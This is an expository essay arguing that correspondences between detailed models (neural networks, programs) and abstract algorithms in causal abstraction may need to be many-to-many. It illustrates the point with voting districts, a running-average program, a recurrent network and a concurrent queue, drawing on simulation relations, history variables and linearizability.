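# Why correspondences between abstract and detailed models may need to be many-to-many

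## Models at two levels and the maps between them

Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of how a detailed model and a simplified model of the same system can both be correct. The detailed, low-level model might describe the votes of individual citizens, or the activations and weights of a neural network. The simplified, high-level model might describe a district total, or an algorithm with a few named variables. Most work in the field connects the two through an abstraction map, written τ, which is a function from low-level states to high-level states. Many low-level states can map to the same high-level state, which is how the map simplifies, but each low-level state maps to only one.

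The theory gives a precise meaning to the claim that a neural network implements an algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) offers it as the foundation of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover intelligible algorithms from the internals of trained networks. On this account, the claim means that a suitable τ exists. For some systems, however, no such function exists, and for others several functions work equally well. The correspondence may then have to be many-to-many, so that some low-level state corresponds to several high-level states and some high-level state corresponds to several low-level ones.

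### Causal models and interventions

A causal model has a set of variables, a range of possible values for each, and equations that each determine one variable's value from the values of others. Some variables have no equation because their values come from outside the model. A setting of these outside variables is called a context. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of its usual causes. Formally, it replaces the variable's equation with a constant and leaves every other equation unchanged. The notation X ← 1 means "set X to 1".

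A district with three voters is small enough to work through by hand. The variable A is 1 if a campaign runs an advertisement for a proposition and 0 if it does not, and the context decides which. The votes are X₁, X₂ and X₃, with 1 for a vote in favour, and W is 1 if the proposition passes. The equations are

X₁ = 1, X₂ = A, X₃ = 0, and W = 1 if X₁ + X₂ + X₃ ≥ 2, otherwise 0.

The first voter always supports the proposition, the second supports it only after seeing the advertisement, and the third always opposes it. Without the advertisement the votes are (1, 0, 0) and the proposition fails. With it they are (1, 1, 0) and the proposition passes.

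The high-level model drops the individual votes and keeps their total, G. Its equations are G = 1 + A, and W = 1 if G ≥ 2, otherwise 0. The map τ adds up the votes and copies the rest:

τ(a, x₁, x₂, x₃, w) = (a, x₁ + x₂ + x₃, w).

Eight patterns of votes map to four totals. One pattern has a total of 0, three have a total of 1, three have a total of 2, and one has a total of 3.

### The consistency requirement

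So far τ only translates states. Causal models also predict what happens under interventions, so the theory needs a second map, written ω, from low-level interventions to high-level ones. The two maps together have to satisfy a consistency requirement: for every low-level intervention i that has a translation,

τ(outcome of i in the low-level model) = outcome of ω(i) in the high-level model.

In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), Beckers and Halpern describe two ways to reach the same outcome. One can intervene on the detailed model and then abstract the result, or abstract the intervention and then carry it out on the simplified model.

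In the context without the advertisement, suppose an intervention forces the votes to be (0, 1, 1). The proposition passes in the low-level model, and τ maps the outcome to A = 0, G = 2, W = 1. ω translates the intervention into G ← 2, which produces the same three values in the high-level model. ω also translates the interventions that force (1, 1, 0) or (1, 0, 1) into G ← 2.

Forcing only the third vote, X₃ ← 1, makes the total 2 without the advertisement and 3 with it. The intervention G ← 2 is right only without the advertisement, G ← 3 is right only with it, and leaving G alone gives 1 and 2, which is wrong in both contexts. The intervention on a single vote therefore has no high-level counterpart. Beckers and Halpern notice the same problem in a larger version of the example, with 99 voters in three groups of 33, and at first they avoid it by allowing interventions only on the advertisements.

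The requirement can also fail because τ merges the wrong states. Suppose the first voter chairs the district and has a double vote, so the proposition passes when 2X₁ + X₂ + X₃ ≥ 3. The patterns (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) both contain two supporters, but the proposition passes only under the first, so no equation can give W in terms of G. This merge violates the abstract invariance condition, which requires that low-level values merged into one high-level value have the same effects on the other high-level variables.

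### Exact, τ- and constructive abstraction

How much freedom should a researcher have in choosing τ and ω? The most permissive definition in common use is exact transformation, which Rubenstein and colleagues introduced in 2017 and Beckers and Halpern restate. It applies to models with a probability distribution over contexts. For every allowed low-level intervention i it requires

P_H under ω(i) = τ applied to P_L under i,

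where P_L and P_H are the distributions over outcomes at the low and the high level. Every allowed high-level intervention must have at least one low-level counterpart, and ω must preserve order: if one intervention extends another by setting further variables, its translation must extend the other's translation.

Beckers and Halpern argue that this is too permissive. If the only allowed intervention is to do nothing, and a single context has probability 1, any two models count as exact transformations of each other. In a less extreme example, both models have two binary variables, X₁ and X₂. In one model X₂ copies X₁, and in the other the two are unrelated. Let τ be the identity, and let ω pair "set X₁ to x" in the copying model with "set both variables to x" in the unrelated one. This freely chosen ω makes each model an exact transformation of the other, even though X₁ causes X₂ in only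 one of them.

A τ-abstraction removes this freedom by computing ω from τ. To translate a low-level intervention, one applies τ to every low-level state compatible with it. The translation is the high-level intervention compatible with exactly the resulting high-level states, if there is one. For X₃ ← 1 in the district, the compatible vote patterns have totals of 1, 2 and 3. A high-level intervention leaves either one total possible or all four, so X₃ ← 1 has no translation, which matches the result calculated by hand. The definition also requires τ to reach every high-level state, and a matching map between the contexts of the two models.

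Constructive abstraction is stricter still. Every high-level intervention must have a low-level counterpart, and each high-level variable must have its own, non-overlapping group of low-level variables. The map τ then computes each high-level variable from its group alone, and may ignore any low-level variables left over. The district example qualifies, since A and W each form a group of one and the three votes form the group for G. Beckers and Halpern expect this notion to come up most often in practice, and Geiger and colleagues use it for networks.

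An example from Beckers and Halpern shows what the disjoint groups exclude. A low-level model gives an object's velocity v, height h and mass m, and a high-level model gives its kinetic energy ½mv² and its potential energy 9.81mh. Both energies depend on mass, so changing the mass from 1 to 2, with v = h = 1, changes them from (0.5, 9.81) to (1, 19.62). Yet the procedure for computing ω translates "set the mass to 2" into no intervention, because suitable velocities and heights still make every pair of energies possible. The two levels agree if the allowed interventions set either all three quantities or none. Sharing a variable does not make the correspondence between states many-to-many, since each combination of v, h and m still determines exactly one pair of energies.

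### Testing a map inside a network

The map τ is easy to write down for the district, but in a trained network researchers don't know beforehand which activations represent which variable. They therefore propose a map and test it, usually with interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, the base, while replacing some of its activations with those from a run on another input, the source. They also run the algorithm on the base, setting the corresponding variable to the value it has on the source. If the proposed map is right, the network and the algorithm give matching outputs.

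Geiger and colleagues describe a task with two pairs of shapes, where each shape is a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The correct answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (Y₁) and whether the second pair matches (Y₂), then checks whether Y₁ equals Y₂. They build a small network by hand that implements this algorithm, and assign units 1 to 4 of its first hidden layer to Y₁ and units 5 to 8 to Y₂.

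In one example, the base input is pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square, so Y₁ is True, Y₂ is False, and the answer is False. The source input is square, pentagon, triangle, triangle, so Y₂ is True. Copying units 5 to 8 from the source run into the base run should set Y₂ to True, and the network's output does change from False to True. The 81 possible inputs give 6,561 pairs of base and source for swapping one variable and 531,441 triples for swapping both, and the handcrafted network and the algorithm agree on all of them. When the match is imperfect, Geiger and colleagues measure it by interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network's output agrees with the algorithm's. In a network that learned the task by training, the variables may not correspond to separate units, but a learned rotation of the hidden layer can produce coordinates that do correspond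 to them.

Interchange interventions use only activations that some input produces, so they leave τ undefined everywhere else. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) therefore treats agreement under these interventions as a weaker condition than constructive abstraction.

### When a variable is a function of the low-level state

The experiment needs a value of τ for every pattern of activations that occurs. Geiger and colleagues get these values by running the network and the algorithm on the same inputs. If units 1 to 4 hold the pattern z on some input, τ maps z to the value Y₁ has when the algorithm runs on that input. They note that this method fails if two inputs produce the same z but different values of Y₁, in which case the algorithm does not abstract the network under that assignment of units.

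This gives a test that applies beyond networks. A high-level variable is a function of the low-level state exactly when no two situations share a low-level state but differ in that variable. If no such pair exists, the variable has the same value in every situation where a given low-level state occurs, so a function τ can map the state to that value. If such a pair does exist, any function assigns a single value to the shared state and is therefore wrong about at least one of the two situations.

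In the handcrafted network, units 1 to 4 carry differences between the numbers that encode the first two shapes, so every matching pair produces zeros. These units determine whether the first two shapes match, but not which shape comes first, because two triangles and two squares leave the units in the same state.

The test's result depends on how much of the system counts as its state. A network's complete state, including its input units, passes the test for any variable that a deterministic algorithm computes from the input, because two runs with the same complete state have the same input. The test is harder to pass for smaller groups of units and for variables that depend on something other than the current input.

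When the test fails, the levels still correspond, but in a different mathematical form. Suppose a district has two voters. The low-level state is the pair of votes, and the high-level state is the result. The table gives three rules for ties.

| Votes | Function: ties fail | Set-valued map: a chair outside the model breaks ties | Stochastic map: a fair coin breaks ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | fails | {fails} | fails with probability 1 |
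| (0, 1) | fails | {fails, passes} | ½ fails, ½ passes |
| (1, 0) | fails | {fails, passes} | ½ fails, ½ passes |
| (1, 1) | passes | {passes} | passes with probability 1 |

A relation is a set of pairs of low-level and high-level states that may go together. In the example with the chair, there are six pairs. The relation is many-to-many because the votes (0, 1) have two possible results and the result "passes" has three possible patterns of votes. A set-valued map gives the same information by assigning each low-level state the set of high-level states that may go with it. A stochastic map replaces each set with a probability distribution over its members. Deleting the probabilities recovers the set-valued map, but the sets do not determine the probabilities. A function is the special case in which every set has one member, or every distribution gives one high-level state probability 1.

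Adding the coin to the low-level state would make the map a function again, because (0, 1, heads) and (0, 1, tails) are different states. This would be a discovery about the system only if the coin was already part of it, and otherwise just a change in notation.

### Three places where multiplicity can enter

In the case of the tie, the multiplicity is in the correspondence between states. It can also be in the correspondence between interventions or in the high-level model's own dynamics, and in both of those cases τ may still be a function.

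One high-level intervention often corresponds to several low-level ones. In the three-voter district, G ← 2 has three low-level counterparts, so setting the total to 2 does not determine which pattern of votes to set. Lorenz and Tull show that the map between interventions can run in either direction. It runs from the high level to the low level when an intervention names only the variables to set, because setting the total corresponds to setting all three votes together. It runs from the low level to the high level when the intervention also names the values, because several low-level settings then correspond to one high-level setting. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) instead translates one high-level intervention into a probability distribution over all the low-level interventions that map to it. The choice among the three patterns has no effect on the result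 if the votes count equally, but it decides the result if the chair has a double vote.

*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) gives a numerical example of multiplicity in the dynamics. A variable X takes each value from 1 to 100 with equal probability, and Y = X. The high-level model replaces X with Z, which is 0 if X is at most 40 and 1 otherwise. Each value of X maps to exactly one value of Z, so this part of τ is a function. But when Z = 0, Y can take any of forty values, each with probability 1/40, so the high-level description of this deterministic system is nondeterministic. Beckers argues that if X was already as fine-grained as reality allows, no further realistic variable alongside Z can restore determinism.

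With a second effect, A = X, the high-level model also violates the Markov condition, on which most probabilistic causal models rely. Z is the only common cause in that model, yet its two effects remain correlated once its value is known. Given Z = 0, the probability that Y differs from 10 is 39/40, but given also that A = 10, it is zero.

A model can represent this kind of multiplicity directly. In *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2024), Beckers lets an equation return a non-empty set of possible values instead of a single one. Suppose a patient received no treatment and did not recover. A deterministic model must contain some hidden variable that settles whether she would have recovered with treatment, but a nondeterministic model can leave both answers open.

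The choice of variables can change where the same uncertainty appears. If the low-level model of the two-voter district contains only votes, the coin makes the correspondence between states stochastic. If the model also contains the result, τ copies the result, and the coin appears in the equation relating votes to result. A report that a system "has no unique abstraction" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which variables the low-level model contains.

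### The function as a choice

The consistency requirement does not force τ to be a function, because two routes can lead to the same distribution even if the translation between levels is random. In *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, a review of Beckers and Halpern's paper, Wentworth notes that in the most general case both the map on states and the map on interventions could be nondeterministic, but sets this possibility aside for the rest of the review.

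Zennaro (2022), in *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models*, lists determinism among the properties that researchers commonly assume. Without it, a low-level outcome could divide its contribution among several high-level outcomes, which might represent uncertainty about how the levels correspond. Zennaro also reports that all work up to then had assumed functionality, meaning that every low-level outcome has some high-level image. His mathematical reason is that a probability distribution over low-level outcomes then carries over to the high level. This is a good reason to give every outcome an image, but not to limit each outcome to one image, because a stochastic map carries distributions over just as well.

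Zennaro also suggests reversing the direction, so that each high-level outcome maps to a set of low-level outcomes or a distribution over them. These sets can overlap, unlike those produced by inverting a function from low-level to high-level outcomes. In the two-voter district with a chair, "fails" maps to (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and "passes" maps to (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the tied votes belong to both sets. Beckers sketches a probabilistic version, which would need one family of distributions from high-level values to low-level values and another from high-level interventions to low-level interventions. He doesn't develop it, partly because precise probabilities for the interventions seem to require ad hoc assumptions.

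Most later definitions still use a function to relate the two models. *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (2025) builds its abstractions from surjective functions on outcomes. Lorenz and Tull allow the mechanisms in both models to be random, but their τ remains deterministic.

The clearest argument for making the map between levels a function comes from Jenner's (2023) *Research agenda*, which proposes a general theory of abstractions of computations. Jenner represents a computation as a set of memory states with a step function f, and an abstraction as a function a from memory states to abstract states. A good abstraction has an abstract step g such that a(f(m)) = g(a(m)) for every memory state m, so stepping and then abstracting gives the same result as abstracting and then stepping. Jenner expects most real abstractions to satisfy this only approximately,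 and would let g return a distribution over next states, which makes the dynamics random but leaves the map a unchanged. The case for a deterministic map is that abstraction discards information, and a function of the full state can contain no more information than the full state does. This argument assumes that memory still holds everything the abstract state tracks, but programs often overwrite data that their specifications retain. For such cases, software verification has simulation relations, which can pair one low-level state with several high-level states.

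## A running average: an algorithm that remembers more than the program running it

*Prophecy Made Simple* (Lamport and Merz, 2020) describes a small example of a program that can do without data its specification keeps. The system receives integers one at a time and, after each, outputs the average of all the integers so far. Two variables are visible from outside: *in* holds the number just received, or the marker *rdy* when the system is ready for another, and *out* holds the latest average.

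They specify this behaviour twice. One specification has two internal variables, *num* for the number of inputs and *sum* for their total. The other has only one, *seq*, which holds the entire sequence of inputs. Both allow exactly the same visible behaviour. Here the first is the low-level model, "the program", and the second is the high-level model, "the list algorithm".

The list algorithm appends each number to *seq* when it arrives, but the program updates *num* and *sum* only when it produces an output. The inputs 3 and −2 give the following run.

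| Event | *in* | *out* | Program (*num*, *sum*) | List algorithm (*seq*) | Other sequences that fit the program's state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | rdy | 0 | (0, 0) | ⟨ ⟩ | none |
| Receive 3 | 3 | 0 | (0, 0) | ⟨3⟩ | none |
| Output | rdy | 3 | (1, 3) | ⟨3⟩ | none |
| Receive −2 | −2 | 3 | (1, 3) | ⟨3, −2⟩ | none |
| Output | rdy | ½ | (2, 1) | ⟨3, −2⟩ | ⟨k, 1 − k⟩ for every integer k except 3 |

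Until the last row, the program's state determines the sequence. When −2 has just arrived, the program holds the number −2, a count of 1 and a sum of 3, which together can only come from 3 followed by −2. The last output step adds −2 to the sum and overwrites *in*. The new sum, 1, could also come from 0 followed by 1, which would leave every variable, visible or internal, with the same value. The program's state therefore no longer determines the sequence, so no τ from program states to sequences exists.

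### Simulation relations

Robin Milner was working on the correspondence between such pairs of programs by 1970. *where simulation came from* (2025), a short history of the idea, reproduces a handwritten memo in which he observes that programmers often choose an efficient but unnatural representation for their data but still think in terms of the natural one. They must then be aware of "the mapping – or whatever it is" between the two. Milner hoped for a function from the states of the real program to those of an unwritten ideal program. In his example, the real program works on arrays of characters and the ideal one on strings, and the arrays determine the strings. In the running average, the program's state does not determine the algorithm's, so the correspondence cannot be a function of this kind.

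A simulation relation is a set of pairs of low-level and high-level states that meets two conditions. In the version that Lynch and Vaandrager (1994), in *Forward and Backward Simulations Part I*, call a forward simulation, they are:

1. The relation pairs every low-level start state with at least one high-level start state.
2. If the relation pairs s with u, and the low-level model can step from s to s′, then the high-level model can go from u to some state u′ that the relation pairs with s′. It may take any number of steps, including none, but they must produce the same visible events.

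If the relation is a function, Lynch and Vaandrager call it a refinement. In general, the second condition must hold for every u that the relation pairs with s, including those that did not occur in the run being considered.

For the running average, let the relation pair a program state with a state of the list algorithm when the two agree on *in* and *out* and one of the following holds:

- *in* is *rdy*, and *num* and *sum* are the length and total of *seq*;
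- *in* is a number, that number is the last entry of *seq*, and *num* and *sum* are the length and total of the entries before it.

At the start, (0, 0) corresponds to the empty list. When 3 arrives, the list becomes ⟨3⟩. Its last entry matches *in*, and nothing comes before it, which fits (0, 0). The output step takes the program to (1, 3), the length and total of ⟨3⟩, and both models output 3. When −2 arrives, only 3 comes before it, which fits (1, 3). The next output step takes the program to (2, 1), the length and total of ⟨3, −2⟩, and both models output ½.

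The relation also pairs (2, 1) with ⟨0, 1⟩, so the condition has to hold from there too. If 5 arrives next, the list becomes ⟨0, 1, 5⟩ and the list algorithm outputs 6/3 = 2. The program moves to (3, 6) and also outputs 2. The same reasoning works for any related pair and any input x. When x arrives, the list algorithm adds it to the end of the list, and the program still holds the length and total of the earlier inputs. In the output step, the program adds 1 to the length and x to the total, which gives the length and total of the whole list.

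This check does not involve a complete run. The proof technique is to write down the related pairs and then check the conditions on each pair separately. Davide Sangiorgi, a computer scientist and former doctoral student of Milner's who is quoted in *where simulation came from*, says this technique may be the most important contribution of Milner's early papers.

Lynch and Vaandrager prove that if a simulation exists, the high-level model can produce every sequence of visible events that the low-level model can. Conversely, if the high-level model is deterministic and can produce every finite sequence of visible events that the low-level model can, then a simulation exists. One can construct it by pairing a low-level state with a high-level state whenever the same visible events can lead to both. In this case, showing that a simulation exists therefore establishes no more than showing that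 the behaviour matches, and matching behaviour alone is weak evidence of which algorithm a system runs.

### Detail on both sides

In the running average, a function does exist in the other direction, giving *num* and *sum* from *in* and *seq*. They are the length and total of *seq*, leaving out the last entry if *in* still holds it. Lamport and Merz use this function to prove that the list specification implements the one with two numbers. If a machine stored the list, "it keeps a count and a sum" would be an abstraction of that machine with an ordinary τ.

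So far the relation is one-to-many, because a program state can correspond to many states of the list algorithm, but each of those corresponds to only one program state. A small change to the program makes the relation many-to-many. Suppose the program keeps *sum* in one of two memory cells, left or right, and the operating system sometimes moves it from one to the other. The program's state now includes the cell, as in (2, 1, left). The relation ignores the cell, so each state of the list algorithm now corresponds to two program states. The relation is still a simulation, because the list algorithm can match a move between cells by taking no steps.

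The program state (2, 1, left) corresponds to several algorithm states, including ⟨3, −2⟩ and ⟨0, 1⟩, and the algorithm state ⟨3, −2⟩ corresponds to both (2, 1, left) and (2, 1, right). The correspondence is therefore no longer a function in either direction. The abstraction map τ is supposed to discard details such as the memory cell, but it cannot supply the individual inputs, because the program does not store them.

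This relation still has a simple structure. Between inputs, a program state corresponds to a sequence exactly when they agree on the count, the sum and the last output. The states therefore fall into separate blocks, and within a block every program state corresponds to every sequence. The states in the two-voter district with an outside chair don't divide this way, because a tie and a unanimous vote share one possible result but not the other.

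### Adding the history to the program

One way to restore a function is to add the missing information to the low-level model with a history variable, an auxiliary variable that records something about the past. For the running average, Lamport and Merz add a variable h that starts as the empty sequence. Each input step appends the new number to h, and each output step leaves h unchanged. The function from the enlarged program to the list algorithm sets *seq* equal to h.

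Adding h must not change what the program does. *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+* (Lamport and Merz, 2017), a guide for engineers who use the TLA+ specification language, gives a general rule that guarantees this. The initial value of h may depend on the other variables. Its value after a step may depend on its previous value and on the values of the other variables before and after the step. The other variables may never depend on h. Hiding h then gives back the original specification, and since h exists only for the proof, nobody has to build it into the hardware or software.

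Lynch and Vaandrager showed that if only one run leads to each low-level state, any simulation can be cut down to a function. The function assigns each start state a high-level partner, and each later state a partner that matches the step leading to it. These choices cannot conflict, because each state can be reached in only one way. In the original program they do conflict, because the runs on 3, −2 and on 0, 1 end in the same program state, which must be paired with ⟨3, −2⟩ for the first run and ⟨0, 1⟩ for the second. Adding a history variable that records the complete run removes the conflict, since the two runs then end in different states.

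The same repair works for a simulation relation of any shape. Lynch and Vaandrager build a larger model whose states are the related pairs themselves. One of its states is

((2, 1, left), ⟨3, −2⟩),

and another is ((2, 1, left), ⟨0, 1⟩). A pair can start where both of its members can start, and it can step where both members can make matching moves. Two functions lead out of this model. The first keeps the program state and drops the list, and the second does the opposite:

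program state ← (program state, list) → list.

Both functions preserve the steps of the models, and every step of the original program still has a counterpart in the larger one. Lynch and Vaandrager prove that a forward simulation exists exactly when one can enlarge the low-level model as a history variable does, and then map the result to the high-level model with a function. They describe this as a precise form of a folklore result.

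A many-to-many relation and a pair of functions are thus two notations for the same correspondence. In the second notation, the function into the high-level model is defined on the program together with a record of its inputs, rather than on the program alone. Every run has a sequence of inputs, so this record is real, unlike the coin that might be added to the two-voter district. But one could attach the same record to a program that ignores its inputs and always outputs 0. That program would fail the comparison of outputs, yet h would still hold the correct list throughout. The list's presence in h is therefore no evidence that the program stores it.

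History variables are enough here because the missing information is about the past. When a high-level state depends on what happens later, verification uses prophecy variables, which hold predictions.

### Merging states that no input can tell apart

The alternative is to keep the program as it is and give the algorithm fewer states. The sequences ⟨3, −2⟩ and ⟨0, 1⟩ lead to the same outputs whatever inputs follow, so a high-level model that treats them as one state behaves as before. For deterministic models with matching outputs, merging all such states makes the mapping from program states to algorithm states a function again.

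To prove this, we count each input and the output that follows it as a single step, which removes the difference in timing. We assume that both models are deterministic and give the same outputs for every finite sequence of inputs. We call two high-level states equivalent if every finite sequence of further inputs produces the same outputs from both.

Merging equivalent states gives a well-defined model. If u and v are equivalent and both receive the input x, they produce the same output, and their next states are equivalent. If the next states were not equivalent, some sequence of inputs would distinguish them, and the same sequence with x in front would distinguish u from v.

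Suppose that two input histories bring the low-level model to the same state s, while they bring the high-level model to u and u′ respectively. If both models then receive the same further inputs after each history, the low-level model gives the same outputs both times, because it starts from s. The high-level model matches the low-level one after either history, so its outputs from u equal its outputs from u′. This holds for any further inputs, so u and u′ are equivalent. All the high-level states that can accompany s therefore merge into one, and τ(s) can be that merged state.

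This τ also respects steps. If an input x takes the low-level model from s to t, it takes the high-level model from u to some state w that accompanies t. So τ(t) is the merged state containing w, and x leads from τ(s) to that same merged state. The proof also covers the version with two memory cells if we count a move between cells as an extra input that leaves the list algorithm's state unchanged.

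The proof requires the low-level model to be deterministic. In the two-voter district, the chair can settle the same tie either way, so merging every pair of results that can follow from the same votes would merge "passes" with "fails" and leave a high-level model with only one possible result.

For the running average one can calculate which sequences merge. Let two sequences have lengths m and n and totals S and T. If they are equivalent, the next input 0 must give equal averages, and so must the next input 1:

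S/(m + 1) = T/(n + 1) and (S + 1)/(m + 1) = (T + 1)/(n + 1).

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 1/(m + 1) = 1/(n + 1), so m = n, and then S = T. Conversely, sequences with the same length and total produce the same averages from then on. The current average alone does not determine later averages. For example, ⟨2⟩ and ⟨2, 2⟩ both have an average of 2, but if 8 arrives next, their averages become 5 and 4.

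The merged states correspond one to one with the possible pairs of count and sum, so the merged list algorithm is the original program with its states renamed and its memory cells left out. Merging the states restores the function, but the algorithm it maps to no longer contains a list.

In a second, similar example from Lamport and Merz, a server receives integers and replies whether each is the highest so far, the lowest so far, both or neither. One specification stores the set of all inputs, and the other stores only the minimum and maximum. The sets {1, 5} and {1, 3, 5} both correspond to a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 5, and no later reply can depend on whether 3 was an input.

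Well before anyone applied the idea to networks, software engineers had a name for such surplus states. Cliff Jones, who helped develop VDM, a method for deriving programs from formal specifications, called it implementation bias. A specification is biased, relative to a given set of operations, if it has different states that no sequence of those operations can distinguish. In Jones's example, a specification of a queue keeps every item that ever joined, along with a count of how many have left. The list a, b, c with one departure behaves the same as the list b, c with none. A function maps the states of this specification to those of one that keeps only the waiting items, but it has no inverse because it maps both of these states to the list b, c.

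Bias depends on which operations the system must support. Suppose the averaging system also had to undo its last input on request. Undoing would return the average to 3 after the inputs 3 and −2, but to 0 after 0 and 1. The two sequences would no longer be equivalent, and the program that stores only two numbers could not produce the right outputs. So whether a stored list is surplus depends on all the inputs and outputs under consideration.

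Jones thought some biased specifications should be left as they are. One example was the calculation of an average and a standard deviation. The obvious specification stores all the numbers, while an unbiased one has to rely on subtle properties of the formulas. Another example was a specification whose full set of operations is not yet known. For such cases, he replaced the usual function from program states to specification states with a relation. Lamport and Merz similarly argue that although one can object to a specification that keeps more of the past than its implementation needs, the extra information sometimes makes the specification simpler.

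### A network that keeps only the count and the sum

Suppose a recurrent network learns to output running averages. Such a network reads its inputs one at a time and carries some activations forward from each step to the next. Suppose also that these activations encode only the count and sum of the inputs. Someone then claims that the network implements averaging over a stored list.

This is partly true. The network gives the same outputs as the list algorithm on every input sequence, and a simulation relation matches each of its steps with a step of that algorithm. The list's length and total are functions of the network's state, so interchange interventions can test them. For example, if the base run has received 3 and −2 and the source run has received 4, 4 and 1, copying the carried activations from the source into the base should change the base's length and total from (2, 1) to (3,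 9). If 7 arrives next, the network should output 16/4 = 4, as the list algorithm does with ⟨4, 4, 1, 7⟩.

The network does not store the list. It is in the same state after 3, −2 as after 0, 1, so no probe (a function fitted to read a value from activations) can recover the first input in both cases. A probe could still be perfectly accurate on a narrow data set. If the first input were always between 0 and 9 and the second always a multiple of 10, a sum of 47 could only come from 7 and 40. On those inputs the state determines the list, so τ exists, although the network does the same arithmetic as before. A probe that recovers the individual entries would therefore be weak evidence that the network stores the list, unless the data included different lists with the same length and total.

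Interventions on single entries fail for the same reason. Suppose an intervention sets the second entry to 5, and the next input is 1. Starting from ⟨3, −2⟩, the list algorithm outputs (3 + 5 + 1)/3 = 3. Starting from ⟨0, 1⟩, it outputs (0 + 5 + 1)/3 = 2. The network is in the same state before both interventions, so any fixed rule for changing that state produces the same output both times, and that output is wrong in at least one case.

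A researcher who has recorded the inputs can get around this problem. To replace −2 with 5, she adds 7 to the sum, and to replace 1 with 5, she adds 4. The network then outputs 3 and 2, as the list algorithm requires. But she can calculate the 7 and the 4 only from her record, which serves as the history variable h. The experiment would succeed on every trial even though the list is stored in her record and not in the network.

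## A concurrent queue: an abstract state that depends on what happens next

The program's state in the running average lacked information about past inputs, which a record of those inputs could supply. A high-level state can also depend on future events. *Linearizability* (Herlihy and Wing, 1990) describes a queue for which no function maps low-level states to high-level states, even if the low-level states record the entire past.

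A queue has two operations. Enqueue adds an item at the back, and dequeue removes the item at the front and returns it. The high-level state is the list of waiting items, written with the front on the left, so in ⟨x, y⟩, x leaves first. When processes take turns, each operation has a clear effect on this list. The difficulty starts when operations by different processes overlap.

### Linearizability

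Linearizability is a standard of correctness for overlapping operations. An execution is linearizable if one can choose an instant between the start and end of each operation so that performing the operations one at a time, in the order of those instants, gives the results the processes received. An operation that ends before another starts must come first, but two operations that overlap can go in either order as long as it fits the results. An operation that has started but not ended may or may not have taken effect.

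Suppose process A enqueues x while process B enqueues y, and process C then dequeues. The table follows an example from Herlihy and Wing and lists every queue that fits the visible events so far.

| Visible event | Queues that fit |
|---|---|
| A starts to enqueue x | ⟨ ⟩, ⟨x⟩ |
| B starts to enqueue y | ⟨ ⟩, ⟨x⟩, ⟨y⟩, ⟨x, y⟩, ⟨y, x⟩ |
| B's enqueue ends | ⟨y⟩, ⟨x, y⟩, ⟨y, x⟩ |
| A's enqueue ends | ⟨x, y⟩, ⟨y, x⟩ |
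| C starts to dequeue | ⟨x, y⟩, ⟨y, x⟩, ⟨x⟩, ⟨y⟩ |
| C receives x | ⟨y⟩ |

To an outside observer, the order of x and y stays open until C receives an item.

### One array, two futures

The low-level model stores the queue in an array with slots numbered from 1, all empty at the start. A counter called *back* holds the number of the next unused slot. An enqueuer takes two steps:

1. It reads *back* and adds 1 to it, which reserves a slot.
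2. It stores its item in that slot.

A dequeuer reads *back* to set its search range and then goes through the reserved slots in order, starting at slot 1. At each slot it swaps the contents for an empty marker. If the slot held an item, the dequeuer returns it. If it reaches the end of its range without finding an item, it starts again. Each step is indivisible, but the steps of different processes can interleave in any order.

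The dequeuer has to fix its range before it scans, or it could return items out of order. Gong and Wing (1990) give an example in *A Library of Concurrent Objects and Their Proofs of Correctness*. A dequeuer finds slot 1 empty because the enqueuer of x has reserved it but not yet filled it. The enqueuer then stores x and finishes, and another process then enqueues y in slot 2. If the dequeuer reread *back* and moved on to slot 2, it would return y, even though the enqueue of x ended before the enqueue of y began. With a fixed range, it goes back to slot 1 and finds x.

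The critical state arises when A reserves slot 1, and B then reserves slot 2, stores y and finishes. A has not yet stored x, so slot 1 is still empty. Two things can happen next:

- A pauses and C dequeues. C finds slot 1 empty, moves on to slot 2 and returns y.
- A stores x and finishes, and then C dequeues. C finds x in slot 1 and returns it.

Both outcomes are linearizable, because the two enqueues overlapped. But τ cannot map the critical state to a single queue. B's enqueue has ended, so the queue must contain y, which leaves ⟨y⟩, ⟨y, x⟩ and ⟨x, y⟩. If it is ⟨x, y⟩, the next dequeue must return x, but C returns y if A pauses. If it is ⟨y⟩ or ⟨y, x⟩, x is behind y once A has finished, so the next dequeue must return y, but C returns x.

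A history variable can't resolve this, because both futures begin with the same past. A record of every step up to the critical state is the same in both, so a function of the state and the record still gives only one queue. The other repair for the running average, merging high-level states that behave the same on all further input, fails too, because the next dequeue gives different results for ⟨x, y⟩ and ⟨y, x⟩.

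### An abstraction function with several values

Herlihy and Wing respond by letting the abstraction function return a non-empty set of queues. The set contains every ordering of the array's stored items in which one item comes before another whenever its enqueuer stored it before the other's enqueuer reserved a slot. The array does not hold these times, so the proof keeps them in an auxiliary variable. With x in slot 1 and y in slot 2, the set is {⟨x, y⟩} if A stored x before B reserved its slot, and {⟨x, y⟩, ⟨y, x⟩} if the two enqueues overlapped.

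The correctness proof then shows that every queue in this set always fits the visible events. Since the set is never empty, at least one such queue exists, so the execution is linearizable. The set may leave out some queues that fit the visible events, because the array may already determine an order that an outside observer cannot yet infer.

In the critical state the array contains only y, so their function gives {⟨y⟩}. When A stores x, the set becomes {⟨x, y⟩, ⟨y, x⟩}. But no enqueue leads from ⟨y⟩ to ⟨x, y⟩, because new items join at the back. In *A Sound and Complete Proof Technique for Linearizability of Concurrent Data Structures*, Schellhorn, Derrick and Wehrheim (2014) observe that this correspondence is not a simulation, and that the original proof therefore needs extra lemmas about whole histories. A step-by-step proof needs ⟨x, y⟩ to be among the possible queues before A stores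 x.

### Prophecy variables

In *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (1988), Abadi and Lamport say the queue was the first example they had seen in which history variables were not enough. They trace one kind of failure to a high-level model that makes a choice "before it has to be" made. In their simplest example, a system displays ten arbitrary values one after another. The high-level model chooses all ten before displaying any, while the low-level model chooses each one as it displays it. The visible behaviour is the same, but before the first display the high-level state contains ten values that the low-level model has not yet chosen.

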